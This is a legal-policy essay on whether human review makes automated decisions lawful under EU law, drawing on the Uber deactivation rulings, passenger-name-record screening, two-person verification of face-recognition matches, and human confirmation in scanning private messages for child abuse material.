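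Uber's software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud. Two members of an operational risk team then reviewed the cases, and internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's information, according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Both had to agree before Uber closed an account, the law firm De Clercq reports. At first instance, the parties mostly disputed whether this review meant the decisions were not "solely" automated, EU Law Analysis (2021) explains. The district court accepted Uber's description in 2021 and found meaningful human intervention.

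On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal came to the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or given them a chance to respond. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summarises the court's view that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber gave no examples or figures of drivers its Kraków team had spoken to after a first warning and a temporary block, before deciding whether to close the account permanently. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which nobody disputed, and the court therefore found actual human intervention plausible.

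The two courts considered much the same procedure but differed on whether Uber's account of it was enough. The appeal court wanted evidence of what the employees had done in the individual case. This follows from the GDPR's accountability principle, which requires the controller to demonstrate that it complies, and drivers could hardly prove what employees had done in an office in Kraków.

The evidence the court accepted is open to criticism, however, because an interview shows that a human was involved but not that the human was willing to change the result. A company could hold a short, scripted conversation with every driver and close the account regardless. An employee might also study the trip data carefully, reject half of the software's alerts and never call a driver. Uber could perhaps have won with records of such reviews, but it did not produce any.

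In the related cases, the court largely granted the drivers' requests for information about Uber's matching of passengers with drivers, its fares and Ola's fraud probability score. According to Metikoš, the companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and their relative weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. Trade secrecy did not justify withholding everything. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not fully complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to the EU agency Eurofound (2023).

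On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824.99 million against Uber for closing certain accounts by fully automated means between 2018 and 2022 and for telling drivers too little about it, according to Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*. Uber disputes the decision and will appeal. According to the compliance company VinciWorks, Uber says its current systems include human reviews. Those reviews may matter for the future, but reviews introduced later cannot make up for the lack of human intervention in earlier decisions.

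A pending collective action raises the question of what counts as a significant effect. In Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from its writ, the foundation alleges that Uber's software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human involvement. Because a single ride is worth only a few euros, the foundation relies on the total effect. It cites a preliminary estimate by the consultancy Oxera that 48% of drivers in a Dutch data set earned less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. These are one party's figures, but if the court accepts them, many small automated decisions could together affect a person as significantly as one large one.

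### A health-risk score

Suppose a company uses prescriptions and hospital records to score how likely people are to need expensive treatment, and sells the scores to insurers. If an insurer rejects almost everyone above a certain score, the situation closely resembles SCHUFA. The company makes a decision when it calculates the score, even if an employee of the insurer signs each rejection.

The health data make the company's position harder than SCHUFA's. It cannot argue that the score is necessary for an insurance contract, so it needs the applicant's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if applicants cannot get insurance without it. Under *Dun & Bradstreet* the company would also have to give an applicant an explanation, perhaps that the score would have been low enough without one particular prescription. Such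 an explanation is itself health information, so the company must make sure that only the applicant receives it.

The analysis is different when a hospital uses software to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The hospital is normally the controller for both the score and the treatment, and the software company is its processor. No third party holds information that the patient cannot get, so the CJEU's concern about a gap in legal protection applies less. Whether the decision is solely automated depends on what the doctor does, as it did for Uber's staff. If she examines the patient and considers findings that the software did not have, the decision is hers, even if she agrees with the score. If the hospital offers follow-up care to everyone above a threshold and she merely signs the list, the decision is probably solely automated.

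A difficult case in between is a doctor who examines every patient but follows the score almost every time, because experience has taught her that it is usually right. On a literal reading of the SCHUFA judgment, she draws strongly on the score, just as the banks did, but the judgment does not settle whether her examination makes a difference. Nothing in the judgment limits the test to inaccurate scores, although it would be odd if a hospital came under stricter rules because it had bought more accurate software.

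If the doctor sees only the patients whom the software flags, no human considers those with low scores, and a missed case of sepsis may be the more serious error. The CJEU's broad reading of "decision" suggests that leaving a patient off the list counts as one, at least where the list determines who receives care, though a hospital could dispute this.

### What regulators look for

Data protection authorities have described in more detail what a reviewer needs. They all start from guidelines that the EU's national authorities adopted together in 2017 and revised in 2018, which the Spanish authority (AEPD) quotes in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. Under the guidelines, a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", for example by having someone routinely apply automatic results without influencing them. The guidelines do not bind courts, but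 the CJEU relied on them in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

First, the 2018 guidelines require the person involved to have the authority to change the decision. The AEPD gives the example of a prison officer who handles a parole file containing an algorithm's prediction of reoffending. The officer's involvement does not count, because the officer can change neither the prediction nor the judge's decision. Formal authority is not enough if employees are afraid to use it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, describes a Polish system that sorted unemployed people into three groups to decide how much help they received. Advisers could change the classification, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it.

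The competence a reviewer needs depends on the subject. The AEPD would expect a specialist in the relevant field to review an automated diagnosis, because a less qualified person could not make an informed challenge to it. The EDPS thinks reviewers' training should include examples of the system's failures.

Whether a reviewer has enough time is easier to check. The AEPD calculates that an employee who has to review 100 reports of 100 pages each in a day would have to read about 21 pages a minute. The Dutch authority's July 2025 guidance on meaningful human intervention also treats time pressure and unclear screens as reasons a review may fail. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, recommends a maximum workload per shift and no other duties during the review.

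The requirement for information is the hardest to meet when the content is sensitive. Under the 2018 guidelines, the reviewer should consider all the relevant data. The AEPD adds data that the system did not use but the reviewer considers necessary. Without them, the reviewer can only repeat the software's reasoning. But the EDPS checklist recommends masking sensitive data that the review does not strictly require. The two recommendations are compatible only if someone decides in advance what is relevant, which may be hard to do for a health-risk score before opening the file. A reasonable compromise would be to show the reviewer the data behind the score first, and let them open further records if they state a reason. The hospital or insurer would then have to accept that some reviews take longer.

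Finally, there has to be evidence that the review can change outcomes. Under the 2018 guidelines, which refer to "actual influence on the result", controllers should record in the DPIA how far humans take part and at what stage. Levitina would also have the DPIA assess the reviewers themselves, including their qualifications and performance. The EDPS checklist proposes tracking how many errors reviewers detect and how often they override the system.

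The EDPS's 2025 report also proposes that organisations presume a process is automated wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The EDPS says this is practical advice, not an interpretation of the law, but it comes close to what the Amsterdam court required of Uber, which had to prove that its employees had made a difference to the decisions.

### Does a low override rate prove rubber-stamping?

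The easiest evidence of influence to obtain is the override rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer departs from the system's output. An external audit found that Spanish police followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether officers used their own judgment.

The override rate alone cannot show whether a reviewer is really checking the cases. If a system is wrong in 300 of 10,000 cases, a reviewer could reach a 3% override rate by finding every error, or by overriding 300 cases at random, which would correct about nine errors and make about 291 correct results wrong. If the system is wrong in only ten cases, an excellent reviewer would override it once in a thousand cases, a rate much like that of someone who doesn't read the files. In areas such as lending,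 where reasonable people can disagree about a case, there may be no agreed number of errors to compare the rate with.

A high override rate is not reassuring either, because a system that needs frequent human correction is not fit for use, according to the EDPS checklist. Requiring staff to make a minimum number of overrides would only encourage arbitrary ones.

An organisation gets better evidence by finding out what reviewers do when the system is wrong. The EDPS suggests planting errors, where this harms nobody, and recording how many the reviewers notice and how quickly. It also suggests occasionally testing how they decide without the system. When work is not urgent, reviewers can record their own view before they see the output, for comparison. A second person can also check a sample of past decisions, for example 10%. With health records or private messages, each of these checks intrudes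 further on privacy, since another employee reads files that the first has already seen. Planting errors in invented files avoids much of this intrusion.

Legally, a low override rate can matter even if the system is accurate. In SCHUFA, the CJEU inferred from the banks' almost uniform refusals that the score determined the outcome, and did not examine whether the scores were right. This fits the purpose of Article 22, which also gives people a chance to be heard and to contest a decision. A person may have a good reason for a missed payment that even an accurate statistical model would miss. So a company whose staff almost never depart from a score should assume it needs one of the Article 22 exceptions, or be able to show, as Uber could not, what its staff add to the decision.

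### One decision or a whole system

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that a high-risk system be designed so that people can effectively oversee it, while Article 22 GDPR concerns a decision made about a particular person.

| | Article 22 GDPR | Article 14 AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A decision about an individual | The design of a high-risk AI system |
| Main duty | Controller | Provider, while Article 26 covers the deployer |
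| Software without AI | Covered | Not covered |
| Full automation | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Possible, if people can oversee the system effectively |
| Applies from | May 2018 | December 2027 for Annex III uses |

Human review can therefore keep a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR even if the AI system breaches Article 14 of the AI Act. Suppose a bank uses AI to assess loan applications, which is a high-risk use. Its loan officers interview each applicant, study the documents and often decide against the score, so their decisions are not solely automated. But if the software does not indicate what the score means or when it is unreliable, and cannot be stopped safely, the provider has probably breached Article 14.

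Now suppose the bank's software sends refusals to applicants automatically, while trained employees monitor the results on a dashboard. They can see when refusals rise unexpectedly, and they can reverse any refusal or halt the system. This oversight may well satisfy Article 14, but the bank still needs an exception under Article 22. A refusal is a solely automated decision if no employee looked at the case, even if one could have intervened.

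In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop by their causal roles. They compare the first to a gate, because no decision results without that person, and the second to a switch, because that person can step in but need not. On the wording of Article 22, a gate is enough to keep a decision from counting as solely automated. Baum and Laux regard human oversight under the AI Act as a switch with further requirements, since the overseer must be prepared for the task and able to reduce the risks substantially.

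They conclude that a trained monitor who doesn't routinely approve decisions, but can stop the system when something looks wrong, may prevent more harm than an employee who must click "approve" for every decision and may never think about any of them. The argument has some force for errors that are visible only across many cases. If a score is systematically too low for people from one district, an employee who approves files one at a time is unlikely to notice, but someone who compares results across districts could.

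But the argument partly compares poor approval with good monitoring. Authorities and courts already refuse to accept a rubber stamp under Article 22, so a controller has to do more than meet its bare wording. Monitors can also fail. Baum and Laux acknowledge that watching a system demands sustained attention without the engagement of taking part in the decisions. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure whether monitors or approvers catch more errors.

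The timing of the intervention matters too. Someone who reviews the logs once a week can improve later decisions, but the review comes too late for applicants whose cases have already been decided. Monitoring every case in real time would avoid the delay, but at high volume the monitor would have as little time per case as the employee who clicks "approve".

In many workplaces one person has to both make decisions with a system and monitor it. A doctor who uses a risk score decides about the patient and is also best placed to notice that the score has become unreliable. Baum and Laux warn that taking part in a process makes it harder to judge it from outside. They propose a separate overseer who examines patterns across many decisions, and software that flags when the reviewer's judgment differs from an independent benchmark. In a hospital, this overseer could often work with pseudonymised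 results without opening patients' files.

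## Passenger screening and face recognition: checking a machine's match

Police and border software often matches a passenger, or a face on camera, to someone the authorities are looking for. The match may be wrong about who the person is, which was not in doubt in the disputes over credit scores and drivers' accounts, so an officer has to confirm or reject it. EU law relies on such checks when authorities screen air passengers and when they search for faces.

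### How passenger screening works

Airlines keep a passenger name record (PNR) for every booking, which includes the itinerary, contact and payment details, and baggage. The PNR Directive of 2016 requires them to send these records to a national Passenger Information Unit one to two days before each flight between the EU and a non-EU country. Member states may extend the system to flights within the EU. The unit may use the data only against terrorism and serious crime.

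The unit's software compares the records with police databases of wanted people and objects. It also applies predetermined criteria, which are rules describing travel patterns typical of offenders. Examples in a review by the European Commission (2020) include a ticket from an agency that traffickers use, a route that is longer and more expensive than a tourist would choose, and luggage that does not fit the length of the stay.

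The directive prohibits processing data that reveal health, religion, ethnic origin and most other special categories, and national authorities told the Commission that their systems filter such data out. The remaining data can still be revealing. The Court of Justice noted in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), its judgment on the directive, that the records as a whole can disclose a passenger's relationships, finances, eating habits and state of health. The GDPR applies when airlines collect and send the data, and the Law Enforcement Directive applies when the unit analyses them.

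Staff must review every match individually before the unit passes it to the police or customs.

### How many matches survive the check

In 2019 the software flagged 0.59% of all passengers, and the units passed on 0.11% after human review. The figures for 2018 were 0.25% and 0.04%. For every million passengers in 2019, staff looked into about 5,900 people and cleared about 4,800 of them. The Court concluded that at least five out of six flagged people were false positives. By the Commission's percentages, the share was 84% in 2018 and about 81% in 2019, so the Court's fraction is slightly too high for 2019.

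German figures vary more. In 2022 the software produced 441,608 matches with police databases, and staff discarded 80% of them in manual checks, leaving 87,845, according to a paper of the German parliament, the Bundestag. For 2024, the Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* gives 207,409 matches, of which staff forwarded about 90,000 and discarded about 57%. Better software or less strict reviewers could explain the change, and the totals do not show which did.

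All these figures count a match as a false positive if staff rejected it. They do not show how many innocent people staff wrongly passed on or how many wanted people they wrongly cleared. Later results, such as arrests, are only a rough guide to either number. German authorities arrested 1,525 people in 2024 on the basis of passenger data, according to heise online's *BKA*, but many alerts call for something other than an arrest, such as establishing where a person lives or watching them covertly.

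The check also intrudes on privacy. According to the Commission, nobody looks further at the records of passengers without a match, and a false positive intrudes more on a passenger's rights than merely storing the data does. The review that protects an innocent traveller from a police stop therefore also exposes details of their journey to an official.

### What the Court required of the reviewers

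The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights association, challenged Belgium's law implementing the directive. In June 2022 the Court upheld the directive, but only on a narrow reading that limits interference with privacy to what is strictly necessary. Because the software produces so many false positives, the Court held that the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the human check. Careless review by a Passenger Information Unit would therefore undermine the justification for screening everyone, whereas under Article 22 GDPR it affects the lawfulness of a particular decision.

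Staff must look for discriminatory results as well as mistaken ones. They may pass on a match only if they find something in the review that could support a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime. So that decisions do not depend on who is on duty, member states must set clear rules for reviewers, and the unit must set objective review criteria and apply them uniformly.

Objective criteria are easier to write for database matches. If the software has confused two people with the same name, the date of birth will often reveal the mistake. But when a passenger fits a suspicious pattern, the reviewer has no second record to compare and must judge whether the pattern has an innocent explanation. To address this, the Court required the patterns themselves to take account of exonerating as well as incriminating circumstances, and to be based on how people travel, without disadvantaging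 protected groups.

The unit must keep records of its processing, including the individual reviews, so that others can check that it was lawful. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the police must prefer the reviewer's result. Passengers must be able to understand how the programs and the criteria work, including the criteria for the human review. The authorities need not disclose the criteria themselves before a passenger goes to court. In court, the judges must be able to examine the criteria and the evidence. The passenger must also be able to examine them, except where state security is at risk.

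The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria or their weights without human intervention or review, because the directive refers to "pre-determined" criteria. It also reasoned that if nobody can establish why a program produced a match, individual review could become redundant and the passenger could not effectively challenge the result in court.

The textual reason may not apply to a model that developers train once and then leave unchanged, since such a model does not alter its own criteria. The practical reason still applies if the model is opaque, because a unit using it would struggle to show how its staff had checked the results.

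The ruling interprets the PNR Directive, so it does not prohibit the machine learning that face recognition depends on. The reviewer's position is also different, because although she cannot follow how the software arrived at a similarity score, she can look at the two faces. Whether her check is reliable depends on how well people compare faces.

National legislatures have been slow to follow the judgment. Almost three years after it, the EDPB's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) still called on them to amend their laws as soon as possible. The EDPB also wants reviewers to check that the suspected offence has an objective link with air travel, as the judgment requires. The EDPB does not accept a police officer's subjective expectation as proof of that link.

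### What the law requires for a face match

Remote biometric identification means finding out who someone is by, for example, comparing a face captured at a distance with a database. The think tank Future of Privacy Forum distinguishes it from verification, in which a system checks whether a person is who they claim to be, as when someone unlocks a phone. The AI Act classifies remote identification as high-risk, but not verification.

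Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that the Act also distinguishes live identification from later searches of recordings. Adding a short delay to a live system does not make it a later search.

| | Police use of live identification in public places | Police searches of recorded footage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibited, with exceptions | Allowed as a high-risk use, if targeted |
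| Authorisation by a court or independent or administrative authority | Before use, or within 24 hours if urgent | Before use or within 48 hours, but not for the initial identification of a suspect |
| Adverse legal decisions based solely on the output | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Two people must confirm a match | Yes, unless a law waives it | Yes, unless a law waives it |

The last row comes from Article 14(5), which adds to the general oversight requirements that also apply to hospital triage software. In the text published by the European Commission, the deployer may not act or make a decision based on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This duty also starts in December 2027.

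The word "separately" suggests that each person makes their own comparison, but the Act does not expressly require that the second person not know the first person's answer. According to Recital 73, one of the two may be the person operating the system, and it could be enough for the system's logs to record both verifications. An operator has usually seen the software's result before making a comparison.

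The second subparagraph exempts systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum from the two-person rule where EU or national law treats the rule as disproportionate. Police are therefore not exempt by default, and a member state needs a law to exempt them. The Act does not define "disproportionate" or limit the exception to urgent cases.

Article 26(10) in the European Commission's text governs searches of recorded footage. When police use face recognition to look for a particular suspect or convicted person, they must obtain authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to the search. They may never search without a link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of an offence or a specific missing person. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 95*, the search should also be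 limited in place and time, and to a closed set of lawfully acquired footage. The police must document each use in the case file and report annually to the market surveillance and data protection authorities.

Police do not need this authorisation when they first try to find out who a possible suspect is, provided that they rely on objective, verifiable facts with a direct link to the offence. In a typical case, a detective would not need a court's approval to run a shop camera's picture of an unknown thief through a police photo database, although the name the search produces may be the only lead.

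The Law Enforcement Directive already applies to all of this. Under its Article 10, police may process biometric data to identify someone only where strictly necessary and with appropriate safeguards. The processing must also be authorised by law, protect someone's vital interests, or concern data that the person has manifestly made public. For searches of recordings, Article 26(10) of the AI Act is stricter than the directive's rule on solely automated decisions because it has no exception for decisions that national law authorises. It is also narrower because it covers only adverse legal effects, not other significant effects.

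### What a second person adds

The number of verifiers can matter so much because most alerts can be false even when the software rarely makes a false match. Suppose cameras at a railway station scan 50,000 faces, and 10 of them belong to people on a watch list. The software detects 90% of those 10 and falsely matches 0.1% of everyone else. It raises 9 correct alerts and about 50 false ones (0.1% of 49,990). About 85% of its alerts are false because so few of the people scanned are on the list.

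Now suppose that a verifier wrongly confirms one false match in five, and recognises all the correct ones.

| Check | False matches confirmed | Innocent people among those confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 of 59 (85%) |
| One verifier | 10 | 10 of 19 (53%) |
| Two verifiers with independent errors | 2 | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| Two verifiers who make the same mistakes | 10 | 10 of 19 (53%) |

The number of false matches that survive two checks is 50 × 0.2 × *q*, where *q* is the probability that the second verifier also confirms a match that the first has wrongly confirmed. If their errors are independent, *q* is 0.2. If the second always repeats the first one's mistakes, *q* is 1 and the second check adds no protection. If *q* is 0.6, six innocent people would still be wrongly matched after both checks.

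The second verifier also rejects some correct matches. If each verifier mistakenly rejects one correct match in ten, about 8.1 of the 9 remain on average after one verifier and about 7.3 after two. In this example, a second verifier whose errors are independent of the first's spares eight innocent people and misses less than one more wanted person on average. A second verifier who just repeats the first one's answers has neither effect.

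### How a displayed match sways people

An error rate of one in five is realistic for ordinary observers. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* summarises research showing that they commonly misjudge 10% to 30% of pairs of unfamiliar faces, depending on the test. Some people are nearly perfect while others do little better than guessing, so an authority could reduce errors considerably by testing candidates before appointing them as verifiers. The error rate could be higher in practice, because a search of a large database returns the people who look most like the person in the picture.

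Verifiers normally see the software's result, and several experiments have examined how seeing it affects people's judgments. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) showed participants pairs of faces with an on-screen label saying whether they were the same person or two different people. Most labels were right. In all three experiments, participants were less accurate when the label was wrong, which is when a human check is most needed.

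Participants in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* became less accurate when they had to hurry, and a simulated recognition system helped them most under the greatest pressure. But they tended to follow its label even when it was wrong. They also overruled some of its correct answers, so they remained less accurate than the system alone, even though the experimenters had truthfully told them how accurate it was.

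In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) used the real output of a highly accurate system. Only 10% of the face pairs showed different people, which is closer to some real uses than the equal split common in laboratories. Participants who saw only the system's decision leaned towards answering "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. Those who saw its similarity score were no more accurate overall, but the study did not find the same lean towards "match" among them. The system was right about every pair, which no participant achieved.

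Because the software made no errors in that last test, people who disagreed with it could only make things worse. The result can be used to argue against human checks, but it does not show how people would cope with a system's actual errors. These experiments also do not closely resemble a police search. Participants compared two given faces, whereas a detective often has to choose from a list of similar-looking candidates and can look for other evidence. Even so, the bias towards the displayed answer is a good reason to let verifiers record their own judgment before they see the software's.

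It is also a reason to doubt that two verifiers make independent errors, since both may follow the same label. Even without a label, a blurred picture or a close resemblance can mislead both. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* reviews earlier work on pairs, which found that working together helped, but that pairs did no better than their better member or did worse than independent errors would predict. Verifiers who work separately cannot persuade each other, so *q* probably lies between the two extremes in the example. None of these studies measures *q* for trained officers.

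### Mistakes that a person had confirmed

A wrongful arrest in the United States shows how little human checking can follow a face-recognition match. According to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026), police in Jacksonville, Florida, used recognition software on a picture of a man who had sold a stolen car, and it returned Jalil Richardson as an 85% match. The only other step Reason could identify was a photo line-up that investigators showed to the witness and his brother. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and his time cards showed that he had been at work. He spent 86 days in jail and lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. The sheriff's office denies that the software was the deciding factor.

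The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argues that a line-up is not an independent check after a false face recognition match. The software selects an innocent person because he resembles the culprit. Police then surround his photograph with pictures of people chosen because they resemble him, not the culprit. The witness, who remembers the culprit, is likely to repeat the software's mistake and pick the innocent man because he looks most like the culprit.

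In another case, an officer investigating a fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, checked a face recognition match against the suspect's social media pictures and driving licence, according to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*. The suspect, Angela Lipps, lived in Tennessee and had never been to North Dakota. She spent months in jail until her bank records showed that she had been buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. The pictures the officer checked could only show that she resembled the woman in the video.

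British police have relied on a similar check. Officers arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes after a database search matched his old custody photograph with the security footage. He had been at work more than 100 miles away at the time. Thames Valley Police said the arrest rested on the officers' "own visual assessment", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *AI facial recognition technology wrongly targets innocent citizen*. Choudhury says the man in the footage looked nothing like him and seemed about ten years younger. The force apologised for the distress but maintained that the arrest was lawful.

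An EU police force that gave that explanation would probably argue that the arrest was not "based solely" on the software's output, because officers had looked at the pictures. The Amsterdam appeal court's reasoning in the Uber case suggests a stricter test, under which the police would have to show what the officers had contributed. A quick look at a resemblance the software had already found would add little.

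In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky went further, holding that the US constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The plaintiff, Alain Vizcay Osorio, had shown that he was not at the bank when someone presented the fraudulent cheque. The ruling lets his suit against the detective proceed, but the court has not yet decided whether the detective relied only on the match, as Osorio alleges.

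These cases cannot show how often confirmation fails. By June 2026, the ACLU had counted at least 15 such arrests in the United States since 2019, but there is no reliable total of searches to compare them with, and the count would leave out people who pleaded guilty or never learned about the software. In each case, another look at the face failed to clear the person, but evidence such as work or bank records did, or would have.

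### Should police be exempt from the two-person rule?

The exception is easiest to defend for live identification. An alert is useful only while the person is still near the camera, and waiting for a second verifier may let a dangerous suspect leave. The officer can also stop the person and ask for identity documents, which are better evidence than another comparison of photographs. At a border post, the traveller is already at the counter with a passport, so requiring a second officer to confirm the match before anyone may ask a question would add little protection. Small posts may also have only one trained officer on a night shift.

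Defenders of the exemption can add that police remain subject to the rest of Article 14, to the Law Enforcement Directive and to the ban on adverse legal decisions based solely on a match. If two verifiers tend to make the same mistakes, the exemption also removes less protection than it seems to.

But the exception covers the uses where a mistake does the most harm. A false match by the police can lead to detention, which is worse than the embarrassment of being turned away that may follow a shop's mistake. The exception also covers most of the lawful uses, because Article 9 GDPR rarely allows private companies to identify passers-by. The two-person rule would therefore apply to few cases if it were widely waived.

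The burden argument is also weaker than it appears. In the station example, a second verifier who spent two minutes on each of the 59 alerts would need about two hours. That person could work remotely, and the Act allows the verifiers to come from different organisations. Searches of recorded footage, which began the cases of Richardson, Lipps and Choudhury, are rarely urgent. A detective who identifies a suspect days after a theft can wait for a colleague's opinion. Under Article 26(10), such an initial identification may not need authorisation. If national law also waives the second verifier, a single officer could run the search, confirm the match and seek an arrest, subject only to the general rules.

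Waiving the two-person rule is therefore defensible when police briefly stop a person whom a live system has just flagged, provided that the officer checks the person's identity before doing anything more. Waiving it for arrests or for searches of recordings is much harder to justify as proportionate. Where the rule does apply, it protects people best if the second verifier sees neither the software's score nor the first verifier's answer. Both verifiers still judge the same faces, so national law could also require the police to find at least one piece of evidence besides the resemblance before they arrest anyone, such as a phone record or proof that the suspect was in the city. The AI Act would allow this, because Article 26(10) lets member states adopt stricter rules for searches of recorded footage.

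## Private messages scanned for child abuse images

Some email and messaging companies scan their users' private messages for child sexual abuse material and report what they find. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app for young people, currently do so in the EU, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. EU law requires a person to review the content before a company reports an image not previously identified as abuse material, or suspected grooming, an adult's attempt to win a child's trust for sexual purposes. Unlike the police officer who confirms a face match, this reviewer works for a private company and looks at content that the sender expected only the recipient to see.

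### How detection works

Hash matching finds copies of known images. Software turns each picture into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that child-protection organisations have verified. The common tools use perceptual hashes, which change little when someone resizes or compresses a picture. This lets the software recognise altered copies, but two different pictures can occasionally produce matching hashes.

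Australia's online safety regulator put the reported error rate of Microsoft's matching tool, PhotoDNA, at one in 50 billion, according to iTnews' *Platforms “doing shockingly little” to detect abuse material says eSafety Commissioner*. But F-News' *EU-Chatkontrolle* reports that 594 scientists from 34 countries signed an open letter on 1 December 2026 describing widely used matching methods, including PhotoDNA, as much less accurate and secure than claimed. They warn that deliberate attacks could lead to false accusations against hundreds of thousands of users.

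New images have no hash on any list, so companies use classifiers, models that learn from examples to estimate how likely a picture is to show abuse. Classifying a picture requires determining whether the person is a child and whether the picture is sexual. Both can depend on facts the picture doesn't show, which is the main reason classifiers make more mistakes than hash matching.

Detecting grooming in text is harder still, because a child's conversations with a trusted uncle and with an abuser may contain similar sentences. The software searches for patterns and risk factors such as a large age difference.

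The European Commission's impact assessment for its 2022 proposal on child abuse material quoted accuracy figures from the developers of detection tools. The US organisation Thorn could set its image classifier so that 99.9% of the images it flagged in a test showed abuse, but the classifier then missed about a fifth of the abuse images. Microsoft reported 88% accuracy for its grooming-detection tool, meaning that reviewers would dismiss 12 of every 100 conversations it flagged.

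These are shares of flagged items, and they depend on how much abuse material the data contain. Such material is much rarer in ordinary family messages than in a test set, so a larger share of the alerts will be false. According to the scientists' letter, no system for detecting new abuse images or grooming has an error rate below a few percent. If software wrongly flags 1% of harmless pictures, it produces a million false alarms for every 100 million it scans.

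### Why scanning needed an exception

Until December 2020, the ePrivacy Directive's ban on intercepting communications did not cover messaging apps and web-based email, so companies that scanned them had to comply only with the GDPR. A change in the legal definition of communications services then brought these services under the directive. Complying with the GDPR was no longer enough, and few member states had passed laws that would allow scanning.

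Regulation (EU) 2021/1232 filled the gap in July 2021 by suspending the directive's confidentiality rules, under certain conditions, for companies that voluntarily look for child abuse material and grooming. The exception was temporary, pending a permanent law. *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) replaced the 2021 regulation and kept its main safeguards. Under both regulations, companies still need a legal basis under the GDPR, because the exception lifts only the directive's prohibition.

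Companies may not scan audio, and they must use the least intrusive technology available and keep errors to a minimum. Before using a tool, they must carry out a data protection impact assessment and consult the data protection authority, although the 2026 regulation gives companies already scanning a few months to comply. They must tell users about the scanning, handle complaints, and publish annual figures, including figures on false positives. They may keep suspicious content for at most 12 months.

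The regulation also requires "human oversight" of the processing and human intervention where necessary. It forbids companies from reporting new images or suspected grooming to the police or a child-protection organisation "without prior human confirmation". A match with a known image can go to the authorities without anyone at the company opening it. This makes some sense, since a person has already judged the original image.

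Annex III of the AI Act does not list scanning by private messaging companies, so this rule probably matters more here than Article 14. It is also much shorter, and does not state what training the reviewer needs, how long a check should take or what the reviewer must be able to see. Unlike the AI Act's rules on face recognition, it does not require a second reviewer.

Under the rules for text, software that scans messages for grooming may only detect suspicious patterns and must not be able to deduce the substance of a conversation. But a reviewer can hardly confirm a suspicion without reading the conversation, so the required human check intrudes further than the scan is allowed to.

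### The lapse of April 2026

After one extension, Regulation 2021/1232 was due to expire on 3 April 2026. The Commission proposed extending it by two more years. Parliament backed a shorter and narrower extension on 11 March, according to Digital Watch's *EU interim ePrivacy derogation for voluntary CSAM detection expires*, but could not agree with the Council. On 26 March, Parliament voted against an extension by 311 to 228, with 92 abstentions, as Daily Sabah's *EU lawmakers reject extension of child abuse detection rules* (2026) reports. The regulation expired as scheduled.

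Google, Meta, Snap and Microsoft said they would keep scanning voluntarily and called the failure to agree irresponsible, according to Antena 3's *UE a lăsat să expire legea care permitea scanarea pentru abuzuri sexuale*. Without the exception, scanning private messages was unlawful unless national law allowed it. But under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, the companies were still responsible for removing illegal content that they hosted. Their complaint about legal uncertainty was fair, but it did not entitle them to keep scanning.

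Child-protection groups condemned the lapse in a letter signed by more than 245 organisations, according to ECLAG's *Joint Statement on the End of EU Legal Basis to Detect CSA*, and the head of Europol expressed grave concern about future investigations. Companies send their reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to police around the world. During a similar gap in 2021, reports to NCMEC about EU accounts fell by 58% over 18 weeks. This is good evidence that many reports depend on scanning, but it does not show how many children the police failed to find as a result, because a report may concern an old image or nothing illegal at all.

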